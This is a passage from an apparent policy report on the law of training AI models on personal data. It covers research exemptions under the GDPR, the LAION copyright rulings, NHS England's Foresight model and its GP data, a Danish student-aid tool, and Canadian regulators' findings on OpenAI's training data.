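The GDPR is concerned with what a company does with people's data, and a company that trains a model uses those data to build a tool, even if scientists then use the tool to make discoveries. A final training run for a product looks more like manufacturing than an experiment, because it follows a recipe that earlier experiments have already tested. Those earlier experiments have a better claim to count as research. A company could reasonably claim research status, for example, for a separate study of what models retain from their training data, if it published the results and kept the data away from its product teams.

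The non-profit that publishes a dataset does not test a hypothesis itself, so it has to rely on the EDPB's comments on research infrastructure. Collecting, filtering and sorting data for later studies can count as research if it has a clear scientific objective. The EDPB expects such a database to have criteria for which data go in and which projects get access. In its example, a public education agency holds coded records on pupils. Researchers must be qualified and submit a detailed plan with their application. They work through a secure remote connection and can download only aggregated figures.

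An open dataset has none of these controls, because anyone can download it for any purpose. The non-profit could introduce them, but then its dataset would no longer be open. Openness makes the non-profit's work easier to verify but conflicts with nearly everything the EDPB wants from a research database. The EDPB does not say that access controls are indispensable, so an open dataset with little personal text might still qualify.

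### The Hamburg rulings on LAION

Two German courts have treated an open dataset more favourably, though under copyright law rather than data protection law. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the German non-profit behind LAION-5B, a dataset that pairs links to 5.85 billion images with their descriptions. To build it, LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency's website and used software to check whether it matched its description. Kneschke asked the court to prohibit the copying.

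A 2019 EU directive contains two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. One covers research organisations and does not let rightsholders opt out. The other covers everyone, including companies, unless the rightsholder has opted out in machine-readable form.

The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024 under the research exception. It reasoned that research includes preparatory steps if they are meant to produce knowledge later, and that LAION had published the dataset free of charge for researchers, among others. It did not matter to the court that companies could also use the dataset, or whether LAION developed models of its own.

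The Higher Regional Court upheld this result on 10 December 2025. Its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), describes creating the dataset as a methodical and verifiable procedure that belonged to applied research. The judges also applied the general exception. The agency's terms had prohibited bots, but only in ordinary English, and Kneschke had not shown that machines could interpret such wording in 2021.

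Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment reaches. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that the court confined its reasoning on the general exception to the steps before training and left open whether training a generative model is data mining. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* reports that the court also regarded the later use of the dataset for AI training as applied research. The press release supports the narrower account, since it mentions only the creation of the dataset. Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so neither reading is final.

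German law withholds the research exception from an organisation if a company has decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. Kneschke argued that this applied to LAION. He alleged that a company had financed the dataset, and pointed out that the company employed one of LAION's founders and another member. He also cited a 2021 chat in which the founder had supposedly agreed to give a company early access to a smaller dataset for $5,000. The Regional Court held that none of this proved decisive influence, and the appeal court did not find any either.

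LAION would have had a harder time under the GDPR. Kneschke had to prove the company's influence over LAION, whereas a controller that wants research status has to prove its own independence. The Hamburg judges examined the copying of one photograph, but a data protection authority would also look at the publication of the list, including any names in the image descriptions. The appeal court accepted unlimited access as a natural part of an open-source approach, but the EDPB expects limits. The judges also had no reason to consider the privacy of people like the one who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, because the dispute was about a photographer's rights.

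### Whether research status passes to the next user

A company that trains a product on text a university or non-profit collected as research does not inherit the research status. The EDPB treats each organisation that decides its own purposes for using data as a separate controller. In one of its examples, a pharmaceutical company retrieves data from a university's health database for its own study. The university is responsible for the database and the company for the study. In another, a drug company completes joint cancer research with a consortium, then starts developing a product without its partners, and it alone is responsible for that project.

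When one controller passes data to another for research, neither has to test whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, but this does not apply if the recipient wants to build a product. A non-profit that lets anyone download its dataset therefore cannot assume that every transfer is for research, and would also have to justify making the data available to commercial users.

Critics call the movement of data from exempt researchers to companies "data laundering". A September 2022 essay by Andy Baio, cited in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), uses the phrase in its title, which also says that academic and non-profit researchers shield technology companies from accountability. *Unsettled Law* (2024) considers a hypothetical case in which one organisation is not allowed to copy certain data but another is, perhaps because it does academic research. The second organisation publishes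 the data, and the first downloads them. The paper asks whether this is a problem, and whether it matters if the first organisation paid for the collection or was a partner in it.

According to the EDPB, funding a project does not by itself make a company a controller under the GDPR, but helping to determine the project's purpose and essential methods normally does. A company that designs the crawl with a university is jointly responsible for it, even if the company never accesses the data. A company that only provides funding becomes responsible when it downloads the result. It must then meet the full test for a commercial developer, without the extra weight given to research.

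This is a good reply to the legal charge, especially for sensitive data. A national research law might allow a university to store crawled text that includes Berg's diagnosis, but it would not allow a company to train a commercial chatbot on that text.

The charge still has some merit in practice. By the time a company applies the balancing test, someone else has already collected and published the data, so the company can argue that its own use adds little to the intrusion. The Cologne court accepted a similar argument about Meta's use of other people's posts, considering the intrusion slight because the posts were already public and searchable. Authorities may also never learn that a company used a research dataset, since most developers keep their training data secret.

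There is also some evidence that licence conditions get lost as datasets and models are reused. *SHARE* forbids commercial use of its models and also distillation, which means training another model on their output, so that companies cannot get around the ban. Such conditions work only if later users see them. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application on the sharing platforms Hugging Face and GitHub. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item declared no licence. Each category of licence that imposes obligations survived from beginning to end in fewer than 7% of cases, compared with 95.1% for permissive licences, which impose very few conditions.

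The study measured copyright licences, and a missing label does not prove that anyone broke the original terms. But a research group that wants to limit the use of personal text would probably put the limit in the same kind of licence, and it would likely be lost in the same way. The researchers also traced the missing licences to a small number of widely used datasets, so a few publishers could make the problem much less common by labelling their data properly.

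Controlled access would be more reliable than a label, because the recipient never gets a copy of the data. But a company that trains a model inside a university's secure environment and then takes the model away still leaves with something extracted from the data. The EDPB lets a company use the results of research commercially, as the start-up in the bias study may, but does not specify whether a trained model counts as a result. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not restrict what the company does with it. If it still contains Berg's diagnosis, selling it is a new use of his data, and the company needs its own legal basis and Article 9 exception.

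## Health and welfare records reused to train models

Hospitals, GP practices and benefits offices hold detailed records about people who had little choice but to supply them. A public body can train a model on such records without scraping, and it usually knows whose data it is using and how to contact them. In England, researchers trained a model called Foresight on the health records of almost the whole population. In Denmark, a government agency wanted to train a much smaller system on about 3,000 applications for a disability supplement to student aid.

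### The data behind Foresight

Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on the records of about 57 million people, without names or other direct identifiers. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, of over 40,000 types, such as admissions, diagnoses, procedures and medications.

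These events are codes rather than prose. If Tomas Berg, the man in the invented choir post, had been an English patient, the data would contain a code for multiple sclerosis, followed by codes for his prescriptions and hospital visits. The researchers turned each patient's history into a sequence of tokens for training.

*Foresight* (2022) describes an earlier version that used software to convert the text of hospital documents into coded concepts. The team now hopes to add clinicians' notes to the national model. The notes could include details that codes leave out, such as what a patient said about a relative.

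The researchers worked inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a closed platform that the records never leave. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the data or the model. The researchers' own slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), state that the model and its predictions must also stay inside, under the same agreement as the data. This avoids the problem of a company training a model in a university's secure environment and then taking the model away.

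NHS England has a good reason to want everyone's records, because smaller datasets often miss minority groups and people with rare diseases. But people with rare diseases are also the easiest to recognise in the data.

### The pandemic-era power

The disputed part of the training data came from general practitioners (GPs). In 2020 the health secretary issued the COVID-19 Public Health Directions, which told the national health data body, now part of NHS England, to collect and analyse data for COVID-19 purposes. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 requires GP practices to supply the data. NHS England's transparency notice (2026) describes a monthly collection from all active practices, covering patients' identity details and coded information on diagnoses, medication, tests and treatment. The doctors' representatives supported the collection in April 2020 as a "tactical solution" for the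 emergency.

Patients had limited ways to refuse. NHS England agreed to leave out anyone who had registered an objection with their practice, although the law did not require this. The separate national opt-out did not apply to the collection, and NHS England decides case by case whether it applies when researchers receive the data.

The Directions limit the use of the data to COVID-19 purposes, including research "in relation to COVID-19". Foresight is a general tool, built to predict tens of thousands of kinds of medical event, although its first tests were on COVID-19 outcomes. Its supporters can argue that the pandemic also harmed people indirectly, for instance by delaying treatment, and that studying this requires a model of many illnesses. But NHS England's case study lists expanding the model "beyond COVID-19-related research" as a future aim.

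The GDPR's compatibility rule for research would not have settled the matter, because the restriction came from the Directions. The government had to issue new Directions in 2026 to open the GP data to other research.

### Why the GPs' bodies objected

The British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said in June 2025 that they had not known the GP data was being used to train Foresight. In its notice, NHS England promises to consult both bodies on all requests for the data and to put requests for individual-level records before two advisory groups. The BMA and RCGP's joint IT committee asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, and to stop the processing in the meantime. Pulse reported in *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* that NHS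 England had paused the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

GPs had a legal as well as a professional stake in this, because each practice is the controller of its own patients' records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). The law had required practices to hand over the data for one purpose, and they now had to answer patients' questions about its use for another.

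medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by a campaign group for medical confidentiality, gives the most detailed account of how the approval went wrong. Foresight ran under an older umbrella project on cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, led by the charity Health Data Research UK. A board within the charity approved individual studies under that umbrella. medConfidential searched the minutes of NHS England's advisory groups and found no discussion of Foresight.

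In June 2025 NHS England ended this arrangement and sent the charity's pending projects to its Advisory Group for Data, which did not support most of them at first. The group's response casts doubt on NHS England's earlier description of the approval processes as "rigorous", but it does not prove that the group would have rejected Foresight. medConfidential itself thinks the researchers could have done the project safely under the agreed rules.

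### Foresight since the pause

No official account of the ICO's findings has been found. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in its log of information requests, recorded in September 2025 that it had withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the ICO decided that NHS England, not the charity, was the controller, accepted that the project was for COVID-19, and found that it had not followed NHS England's rules. medConfidential is openly hostile to the charity, so its account needs some caution.

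The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, they write that they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and measured its predictions. They had not yet asked to export any results when NHS England stopped their access. Outsiders therefore cannot check how well Foresight predicts anything, although NHS England credits it with "significant potential benefits" in a case study. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that the researchers have not resubmitted the project for approval, and the project remains paused.

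The new Directions of February 2026 offer little help to Foresight, which depends on having data from nearly everyone. They let approved studies use the GP data for research unrelated to COVID-19, but only for participants who have explicitly consented, or who lack the capacity to consent and can be included under mental capacity law. *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (Gray, 2026) names three studies seeking approval, all of which recruit volunteers: UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England.

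In March 2026 a health minister told Parliament that the government would move towards national and regional decisions on access to NHS data for research and planning, according to Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners* (2026). This could suit Foresight better, because it would weaken the role of GPs, which is what started the dispute over the project.

### How a record without a name can identify someone

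Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, called the Foresight data "anonymised" at the launch. medConfidential objects that NHS England replaced the name, address, date of birth and NHS number with a code but left the other fields unchanged. Such data are pseudonymised, and the law still treats them as personal data when held by anyone who can work out whom they describe.

That can take very little information. Suppose a dataset leaves out names but keeps each patient's postcode district, year of birth and diagnoses, and that Berg lives in a district of 25,000 people:

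- About one person in 80 was born in the same year as Berg, which leaves roughly 300 people.
- If multiple sclerosis affects one person in 500, fewer than one other person among those 300 is likely to have it.
- If he had a disease that affects one in 10,000, the expected number of others would be 0.03, so a matching record would almost certainly be his.

A neighbour who already knew these facts about Berg could use them to identify his record and learn the rest of his history, which might include a psychiatric admission or a sexually transmitted infection that he has told nobody about.

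Dates can also identify a patient. medConfidential points out that a woman's record still shows when she gave birth, even after NHS England has removed her children's birthdays. About 1,500 babies are born in England on an average day, and probably fewer than one in a thousand of their mothers will have another baby on any particular later date. Two children's birthdays therefore narrow the search to one or two women. Colleagues, relatives and former partners often know both dates.

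ZME Science reported that an NHS England official conceded that nobody could be certain of preventing identification. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which briefs journalists on research, said the richness that makes health data useful for AI also makes them "incredibly hard to anonymise". Removing more detail would protect patients better but make the model worse at predicting their health.

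Most of the protection therefore comes from the secure environment. A nosy neighbour cannot access it, and an approved researcher who looked up an acquaintance would be breaking its rules. Keeping the model inside the environment also limits who could try to extract any records it has memorised.

### The Danish student-aid files

Denmark pays a supplement to students whose permanent disability severely limits their ability to work alongside their studies. Applicants in higher education were waiting more than six months on average for a decision, according to a government paper published by the Danish parliament. One reason was that caseworkers often had to ask for more medical documents, sometimes several times.

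The Danish Agency for Higher Education and Science planned to work with the software company cBrain to build a tool that would check whether an application came with enough documents. If it didn't, a caseworker would look at it and the applicant could be asked for more. The tool would have no role in deciding who received the money. To train it, the agency wanted to use about 3,000 past applications and their attachments, which contained names, identity numbers, incomes and information about applicants' health and private lives (Rijo, 2026, *Danish watchdog rejects web notice for AI*).

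The agency asked Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, whether this was lawful. In its opinion of 12 June 2024, the authority said existing student-aid law was enough for building the tool, with a public-interest task as the legal basis. But to run it on new applications, the agency would need "a relatively clear supplementary national legal basis".

This distinction makes sense for future applicants, whose payments the tool might delay if it wrongly judged their documents incomplete. It makes less sense for the 3,000 people in the training data, because training is the only use that affects them and they will not benefit if the tool speeds up later applications.

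Datatilsynet required the agency to notify each person by post or digital mail and did not accept a notice on the agency's website. The group was small, the agency had their contact details, and the files contained health data about people Datatilsynet described as "a vulnerable target group". Former applicants also have little reason to visit the site, so most would never have seen a notice there.

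The exception for disproportionate effort in Article 14 of the GDPR would have been a weak defence in any case, because it covers data obtained from someone else and the applicants had submitted most of this information themselves. Article 13 covers data collected directly from people. It requires the controller to inform them before a new use and has no exception for disproportionate effort.

In June 2025 parliament supplied the missing legal basis by amending the student-aid law (Folketinget, *Lov om ændring af SU-loven*). The executive order that followed, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om Uddannelses- og Forskningsstyrelsens anvendelse af kunstig intelligens*, lets the agency use AI on personal data from student-aid cases when this is necessary to support its casework. Its opening provision covers student aid in general, not just the check on disability documents that Datatilsynet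 had assessed. In *L 152*, an answer to parliament, the responsible minister (Egelund, 2025) mentioned deletion, pseudonymisation and encryption as safeguards that the rules could include.

The same act introduced minimum requirements for the documents applicants must send. If these are clear enough, fewer applications will arrive incomplete, and the agency will find it harder to argue that it needs to train a model on old medical files.

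It is unclear whether the tool is in use. In Folketinget's *L 152 spørgsmål 1* (2025), a reply from spring 2025, the minister said that the agency was still preparing a pilot project. As of early December 2026, no announcement had been found that the tool had started checking real applications.

### How these people differ from those on scraped pages

Patients and welfare applicants had little choice but to disclose their information to get treatment or money, and they expected a doctor or caseworker to read it. The Cologne court allowed Meta to use people's posts partly because they were already public, unlike GP records. An institution that reuses health or welfare records therefore needs a stronger justification than a company that trains on public posts, even if the institution has a better purpose.

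An institution that holds health records can also contact the people in them more easily. A developer with a web crawl would struggle to find Berg, but the NHS has his address. Writing to 57 million people would be expensive, and NHS England could argue that it may rely on a general notice because it obtained the data from GP practices. Yet its online notice describes research on COVID-19 without mentioning the training of an AI model, and Datatilsynet would not accept a web notice even for 3,000 people. medConfidential suggests showing patients every project that uses their data in the NHS App. This would cost far less than letters but would miss people who do not use the app.

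Control over access makes mistakes easier to contain. NHS England could stop work on Foresight within weeks because the data and the model were both on its own platform. Nobody can stop work this way on a scraped dataset that thousands of people have downloaded.

Breaking a promise may also do more damage with health records, because people who stop trusting their doctor with information can end up with worse care. *Health data in the headlines* (2026), Understanding Patient Data's analysis of British media coverage, found that the goodwill of the pandemic years had largely gone. Because it did not measure patients' views, it cannot show that anyone has begun to withhold information from their GP.

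### Historical archives

The GDPR does not cover dead people's data, but member states may protect it, and Denmark does so for ten years after death. The English GP dataset includes patients who have died since November 2019. Data protection law no longer covers them, but their doctors still owe them confidentiality.

Public bodies that archive records in the public interest have much the same exceptions as researchers and must adopt the same Article 89 safeguards. Welfare records may also be archived. Styrelsen for Undervisning og Kvalitet (2026), the Danish agency responsible for special educational support, tells students that it passes data to the National Archives under archive law. A company that trained a chatbot on the same files would need its own justification, as it would with research data.

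Historical collections often include information about living people. In 2020 the National Library of Sweden released KB-BERT, a language model it had trained largely on digitised newspapers, including modern ones. Someone a local paper named in a bankruptcy or trial in the 1980s may well be alive, and may have assumed nobody would read the report again. A library could avoid nearly all such cases by using only newspapers more than a century old, but its model would then contain no information about modern Sweden. Private letters are more sensitive still, since neither the writer nor the people mentioned chose to have them published, and a child described as ill in a letter from 1975 would now be in middle age.

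## Canada's findings on the data behind ChatGPT

Canadian law has no general legitimate-interest ground. A private company needs people's consent to collect, use or disclose their personal information, unless a listed exception applies. On 6 May 2026, four Canadian regulators concluded that OpenAI had broken this rule and several others when it trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind early versions of ChatGPT. Because their laws differ, the regulators reached different conclusions on whether OpenAI has since fixed the problems.

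*Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) presents the findings of the federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The findings cover the scraping of training data, which the annulled Italian decision did not rule on.

### A law built on consent

The federal act, PIPEDA, governs personal information in commercial activity. The federal government recognises the laws of British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec as substantially similar, and those laws apply inside the three provinces instead.

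Canada's federal act requires a company to have valid consent and a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Judging the purpose involves weighing the company's need for the information against the loss of privacy, much like the European balancing test. Passing the balancing test gives a European developer its legal basis, but a company with an appropriate purpose under the Canadian act still has to show consent.

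Consent can be implied from the circumstances. However, under joint guidelines from the federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators, a company generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive, if people would not reasonably expect the use, or if a meaningful risk of significant harm remains.

### What the regulators could see

The federal commissioner received a complaint about ChatGPT in April 2023, and the four regulators opened a joint investigation the next month. They took written submissions from OpenAI's lawyers, interviewed employees in San Francisco, in Gatineau and online, and tested ChatGPT in the federal laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024. They did not assess later models or the products that OpenAI's customers build.

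OpenAI refused to let the regulators examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons, so they never saw the training data. They inferred that it "necessarily included" medical details, political and religious beliefs and information about children, because of the kinds of website OpenAI had collected and how few it had left out. Audits of open datasets drawn from the same web archive support that inference. The lack of access matters more for OpenAI's later improvements, which the regulators could judge only from what the company told them.

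According to OpenAI, the pretraining data contained trillions of words, and more than 99% came from publicly accessible sources. OpenAI had collected some of this text itself, and the rest came from archives such as Common Crawl. Less than 1% came from licensed sources such as news publishers, a figure the regulators could not verify. OpenAI had removed pirated, pornographic and other harmful sites and, for GPT-4, sites that compile personal details. It had not removed social media or websites aimed at children, and the regulators concluded that the data probably included discussion forums too.

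Website owners can now use robots.txt to block GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. But PPC Land points out that OpenAI launched GPTBot only in August 2023, after the company had collected most of the text for both models.

OpenAI argued that Canadian law could not apply before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, because it had no office or staff in Canada until then. The regulators replied that OpenAI had built ChatGPT partly from Canadians' information, that this work could not be separated from the later commercial service, and that the company still held the data.

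### An appropriate purpose and an overbroad collection

All four regulators accepted that developing and running ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose. They objected to how much data OpenAI had collected for that purpose and where the data came from.

OpenAI called the personal information in its data incidental to its search for a large and varied body of text. It also argued that the processing was not intrusive, since the data had no index of people and the software turned words into numbers before training. The regulators accepted that OpenAI had not set out solely to collect personal information, but rejected the word "incidental" because it had collected so much. Quebec's regulator added that whether the collection was incidental made no difference under its law, since OpenAI had still collected the information. In the EDPB's draft, by contrast, incidental collection can help a developer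 avoid the ban on processing sensitive data.

The regulators relied mainly on a masking tool that OpenAI developed later to show that it could have used less intrusive methods. If OpenAI could mask names now, they reasoned, then "with innovation and forethought" it could have done so earlier, at comparable cost and with comparable results. This argument is weak because the tool's existence in 2026 does not prove that OpenAI could have built it several years before. The regulators had a better argument in the list of websites, since OpenAI could have left out sites for children without any new technology. OpenAI maintained, however, that models need informal, real-world exchanges to learn how people talk.

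OpenAI also objected that it knew of no earlier case where Canadian commissioners had accepted a company's purpose and still ruled against its use of publicly accessible information. The regulators cited the federal findings on RateMDs, a doctor-review site, as a case where some practices were inappropriate although the overall purpose was not.

### Exceptions for public information, research and journalism

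The federal, British Columbia and Alberta laws exempt "publicly available" information from consent, but regulations limit the term to certain sources, such as directories, registries and publications. Social media posts do not count under the federal rules, and Alberta also requires that it is reasonable to assume the person provided the information. The regulators used "publicly accessible" for other information that anyone can open in a browser. OpenAI did not claim the exemption for its scraped data, and the regulators noted that such a claim would have failed.

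The exemption may not stay this narrow. In a case about the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, an Alberta court recently struck down part of the province's version because it conflicted with freedom of expression.

OpenAI did not claim the research exception for its scraping either. Under PIPEDA, an organisation may use personal information without consent for scholarly study or research if:

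- the research is impossible without the information;
- obtaining consent is impracticable;
- the information stays confidential;
- the organisation notifies the commissioner beforehand.

The regulators found no evidence that OpenAI had collected the text solely for research. They agreed with the company that it might be able to rely on PIPEDA's research exception in appropriate circumstances, which they would have to assess case by case, but they gave no example. The exception covers using and disclosing information but not collecting it, so it would not cover scraping.

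In Quebec, OpenAI cited research to justify using a different kind of data, its users' conversations. Quebec's law permits the use of de-identified information for study or research without consent, but the regulator held that this exception applies to later uses of information already collected and does not relax the rules on collection.

OpenAI also argued that its training data generally fell under Quebec's exception for journalistic, historical or genealogical material. The regulator accepted that articles licensed from news publishers might qualify. For everything else, it applied a test from earlier cases, based on whether an activity informs a community about issues it values, involves original production and follows a discipline aimed at accuracy. In the regulator's view, a chatbot that answers individual questions by statistical prediction does none of these things.

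### Why implied consent failed for the early models

With no exception available, OpenAI relied on implied consent. It argued that the balance of interests favoured an opt-out, citing the benefits of the models, the need for large amounts of text, the impossibility of contacting everyone, its public notices and its safeguards. A European developer would make nearly the same argument for legitimate interest.

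The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators rejected OpenAI's claim that it had implied consent. They found that OpenAI needed express consent because much of the information was sensitive. They also found that people could not have expected their information to be used for training, since many had posted it years before the technology existed and some did not know that others had written about them. OpenAI compared itself to a search engine and cited the Clearview judgment, which held that people who post openly expect search engines to index what they write. The regulators replied that in 2022 search engines were familiar and helped people find existing pages, while ChatGPT was new and produced its own text, some of it false.

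OpenAI also thought it reasonable to assume that information on the open web had been lawfully published. That assumption would be wrong in the invented example of the choir post, where someone else disclosed Tomas Berg's illness.

### How the four regulators came to differ

| Regulator | When a company can train on scraped text without express consent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | If people can expect it and the company has significantly reduced the privacy risk | Conditionally resolved |
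| British Columbia | If people gave the information for an obvious purpose, or received notice and did not decline | Unresolved |
| Alberta | If people voluntarily gave the information for that purpose, or received notice and did not decline | Unresolved |
| Quebec | If the company can show that people were properly informed or, where required, consented | Unresolved on consent and retention; conditionally resolved on purposes, individual rights and accountability |

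The federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that OpenAI had broken the law but could rely on implied consent in future. His reasons were that OpenAI now masked private people's details before training, had retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had promised to explain its practices better. He also thought that people had become familiar with chatbots and so were more likely to expect developers to train on what they post. He cited Supreme Court guidance that courts should read statutes as capable of evolving with technology.

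The argument about expectations is circular in the same way as the EDPB's. It also does not justify using older posts, which the federal commissioner, unlike the Cologne court in Meta's case, did not treat separately. He acknowledged that future datasets would probably still contain posts that are years old or that others published about someone without their knowledge. He accepted implied consent for these too, because they might be a small part of the data and the remaining risk was low. That may be a good reason to permit the training, but people cannot consent, even by implication, to the use of posts they do not know exist.

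The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta could not take this route, because their laws do not contain the words "implied consent" and instead list the situations in which a company can do without express consent. Apart from insurance and pension enrolment, people must have volunteered the information for the purpose in question, or received a notice and a reasonable chance to decline. OpenAI met none of these conditions, and neither safeguards nor changing public expectations can replace them. The two regulators concluded that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" consent for the scraped data. They declined to rule on later models, although the same reasoning would probably apply to any model trained on a general web crawl.

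Quebec's regulator is more open to scraping in principle. It accepts that a website's terms and notices might inform users clearly enough for others to collect their posts for AI training. But a developer has to check this for its sources, make sure that third parties have not published people's information without their consent, and leave the text out if in doubt. OpenAI had no documentation of such checks. A developer could perhaps do these checks for a few large platforms, but hardly for every site in Common Crawl.

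The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists only consent as unresolved in Quebec. The full findings also include retention.

### Conversations with ChatGPT

OpenAI also trains on some of its users' conversations. Goodmans' *Canadian Privacy Regulators Publish Findings and Guidance on OpenAI Privacy Compliance* lists these among the data that OpenAI collected too broadly, but the regulators found training on them proportionate because the company used only a small portion of the conversations, separated them from accounts and filtered them.

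The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators held that OpenAI should have obtained express consent to train on users' chats. OpenAI told users only once that it might do so, and people without an account saw the notice after sending their first message. By October 2023 only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out. The regulators did not take this as approval, partly because until April 2024 anyone who opted out in the account settings also lost their chat history. However, the federal commissioner again accepted implied consent for future models.

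Quebec's regulator considered the notice adequate for account holders but found a more basic fault in OpenAI's default settings. Since September 2023, Quebec law has required technology services to start with their most private settings, and OpenAI had left training switched on. The regulator recommended keeping it off unless users turn it on, but OpenAI's published commitments do not include that change.

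### The masking tool

The federal outcome depends heavily on the masking tool, which looks for details such as names, phone numbers and home addresses and masks them before training. It uses context to distinguish private individuals from public figures and fictional characters, so it can mask a politician's home address and keep the office address. If a text contains someone's opinions or characteristics, the tool is supposed to remove the identifiers that link the text to that person.

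OpenAI tested the tool on a public benchmark of personal details. After further training on a small part of that benchmark, the tool found 98–99% of the details, and 3–6% of its flags or classifications were wrong. In a second test, on 80,000 synthetic chat excerpts, its decisions largely agreed with those of human annotators. The regulators saw the results but could not inspect the tool in use on OpenAI's own data.

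At the benchmark miss rate of 1–2%, the tool would leave between 126,000 and 252,000 of the 12.6 million genuine email addresses that Subramani and colleagues estimated were in the Pile. The Pile is much smaller than the data used to train a current commercial model.

OpenAI has also released a masking model, Privacy Filter, that anyone can download, and OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version internally. The regulators do not name the tool they assessed, but Privacy Filter is probably a version of it, because their scores on the same benchmark are very close. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter "is not an anonymization tool", can miss uncommon identifiers and may perform differently across languages. On another test, its combined score for finding personal details and avoiding false alarms rose from 54% to 96% after OpenAI trained it further on similar text, but the web contains many kinds of text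 that no one has tuned it for.

If the tool worked as intended on the choir post, it would remove Berg's name but leave the sentence about multiple sclerosis. That would protect him from strangers, but people who know him could still recognize him.

### What OpenAI keeps and what it promised

Masking reduces what a model learns, but OpenAI still collects and stores the unmasked text. The regulators' preliminary report had recommended that OpenAI stop collecting from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media and discussion forums. It had also recommended that OpenAI remove from its models what it had collected without consent, or show why this was impossible. OpenAI replied that it could not remove individual items from a trained model, and then retired the two models. Its published commitments do not end the collection from social media or require it to delete the text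 it had already gathered unlawfully.

OpenAI wants to keep old datasets so that it can reproduce and audit earlier work, which it describes as core principles of scientific research. The federal commissioner accepted this for future datasets that OpenAI collects lawfully, provided the company locks them away from model development and regularly reviews whether it still needs them. Quebec's regulator wants OpenAI either to tell users specifically about this purpose or to destroy or anonymise the information.

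People who ask OpenAI what its training data contain about them will often learn little. OpenAI releases information only if it can tie it to the person, typically through an email address or phone number. Otherwise, it confirms only whether the name appears. The federal commissioner accepted this partly because such requests are rare, and partly because text that OpenAI cannot link to one individual may not be that person's information. But Berg's neighbours could link the choir post to him at once, and requests are bound to be rare when few people know that their information is there.

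OpenAI disputes the findings and maintains that it complied with the laws in most respects. It nevertheless agreed to a set of measures with deadlines:

- **6 May 2026:** publish a blog post for Canadians on how it uses data for training, and promote it in the media.
- **6 August 2026:** explain its training sources in more detail, including blogs and other public posts, and warn people without an account about training before their first message.
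- **6 November 2026:** make data exports easier to read, explain how users can challenge them, report on the controls over retired datasets, and test a safeguard that stops its models from giving the names and birth dates of public figures' children who are not public figures themselves.

OpenAI published the blog post on time, according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*. The company must also send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met every commitment. By early December 2026, no public confirmation had been found that it had met the August or November deadlines, though the regulators may know from the quarterly reports.

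### Legitimate interest under another name

In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, published the same day as the report, Canadian law professor Teresa Scassa (2026) calls implied consent a convenient fiction that in this case "moves closer to fantasy". She argues that the federal commissioner used it as a substitute for legitimate interest because Parliament had not reformed the law. She blames the statute more than the commissioner, and sees value in a negotiated result that probably avoids litigation.

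Her diagnosis fits the federal reasoning well. The commissioner weighed OpenAI's needs, the safeguards and people's expectations, as a European authority would, but called the result consent. That label has a drawback, because European law attaches explicit protections to legitimate interest, including a right to object. OpenAI does offer to filter a person's verified details from future training, but only if it can link those details to that person.

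Scassa also notes that Quebec, the only one of the four jurisdictions to have recently modernised its law, has one of the laws least favourable to OpenAI. She thinks this could mean that the new law protects people better or that it gets the balance wrong.

The federal government introduced a replacement for the main part of PIPEDA on 15 June 2026, less than six weeks after the findings. According to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), it is the third attempt in six years and is still based on consent. But the bill adds an exception to the consent requirement for a legitimate interest that outweighs any adverse effect on the person. The law firm Blakes compares this exception to Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. Torys (2026), another law firm, says a company would have to assess the effects on privacy before relying on it. Scassa criticised the previous bill's version, which depended on what people expect,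 as awkward to apply to a case like OpenAI's. If the new exception has the same condition, developers will face the same dispute over old posts and posts by other people.

Gowling WLG listed the bill, introduced in June, as before Parliament. Even if it passes, British Columbia and Alberta will keep their own consent rules until they change them. Scassa expects federal reform to prompt those changes, though she is not sure the laws will then match.

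## Legislation on training without consent: the EU, the UK, Japan and the United States

Canada's federal bill would add a legitimate-interest exception to a law based on consent. The EU is negotiating a clause that names AI development as a possible legitimate interest. The UK has added a broad definition of scientific research to its privacy law, and Japan's government has proposed an exception for statistics that would also cover some AI development. In the United States, a developer usually needs no legal basis to train on public text.

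### The Digital Omnibus, clause by clause

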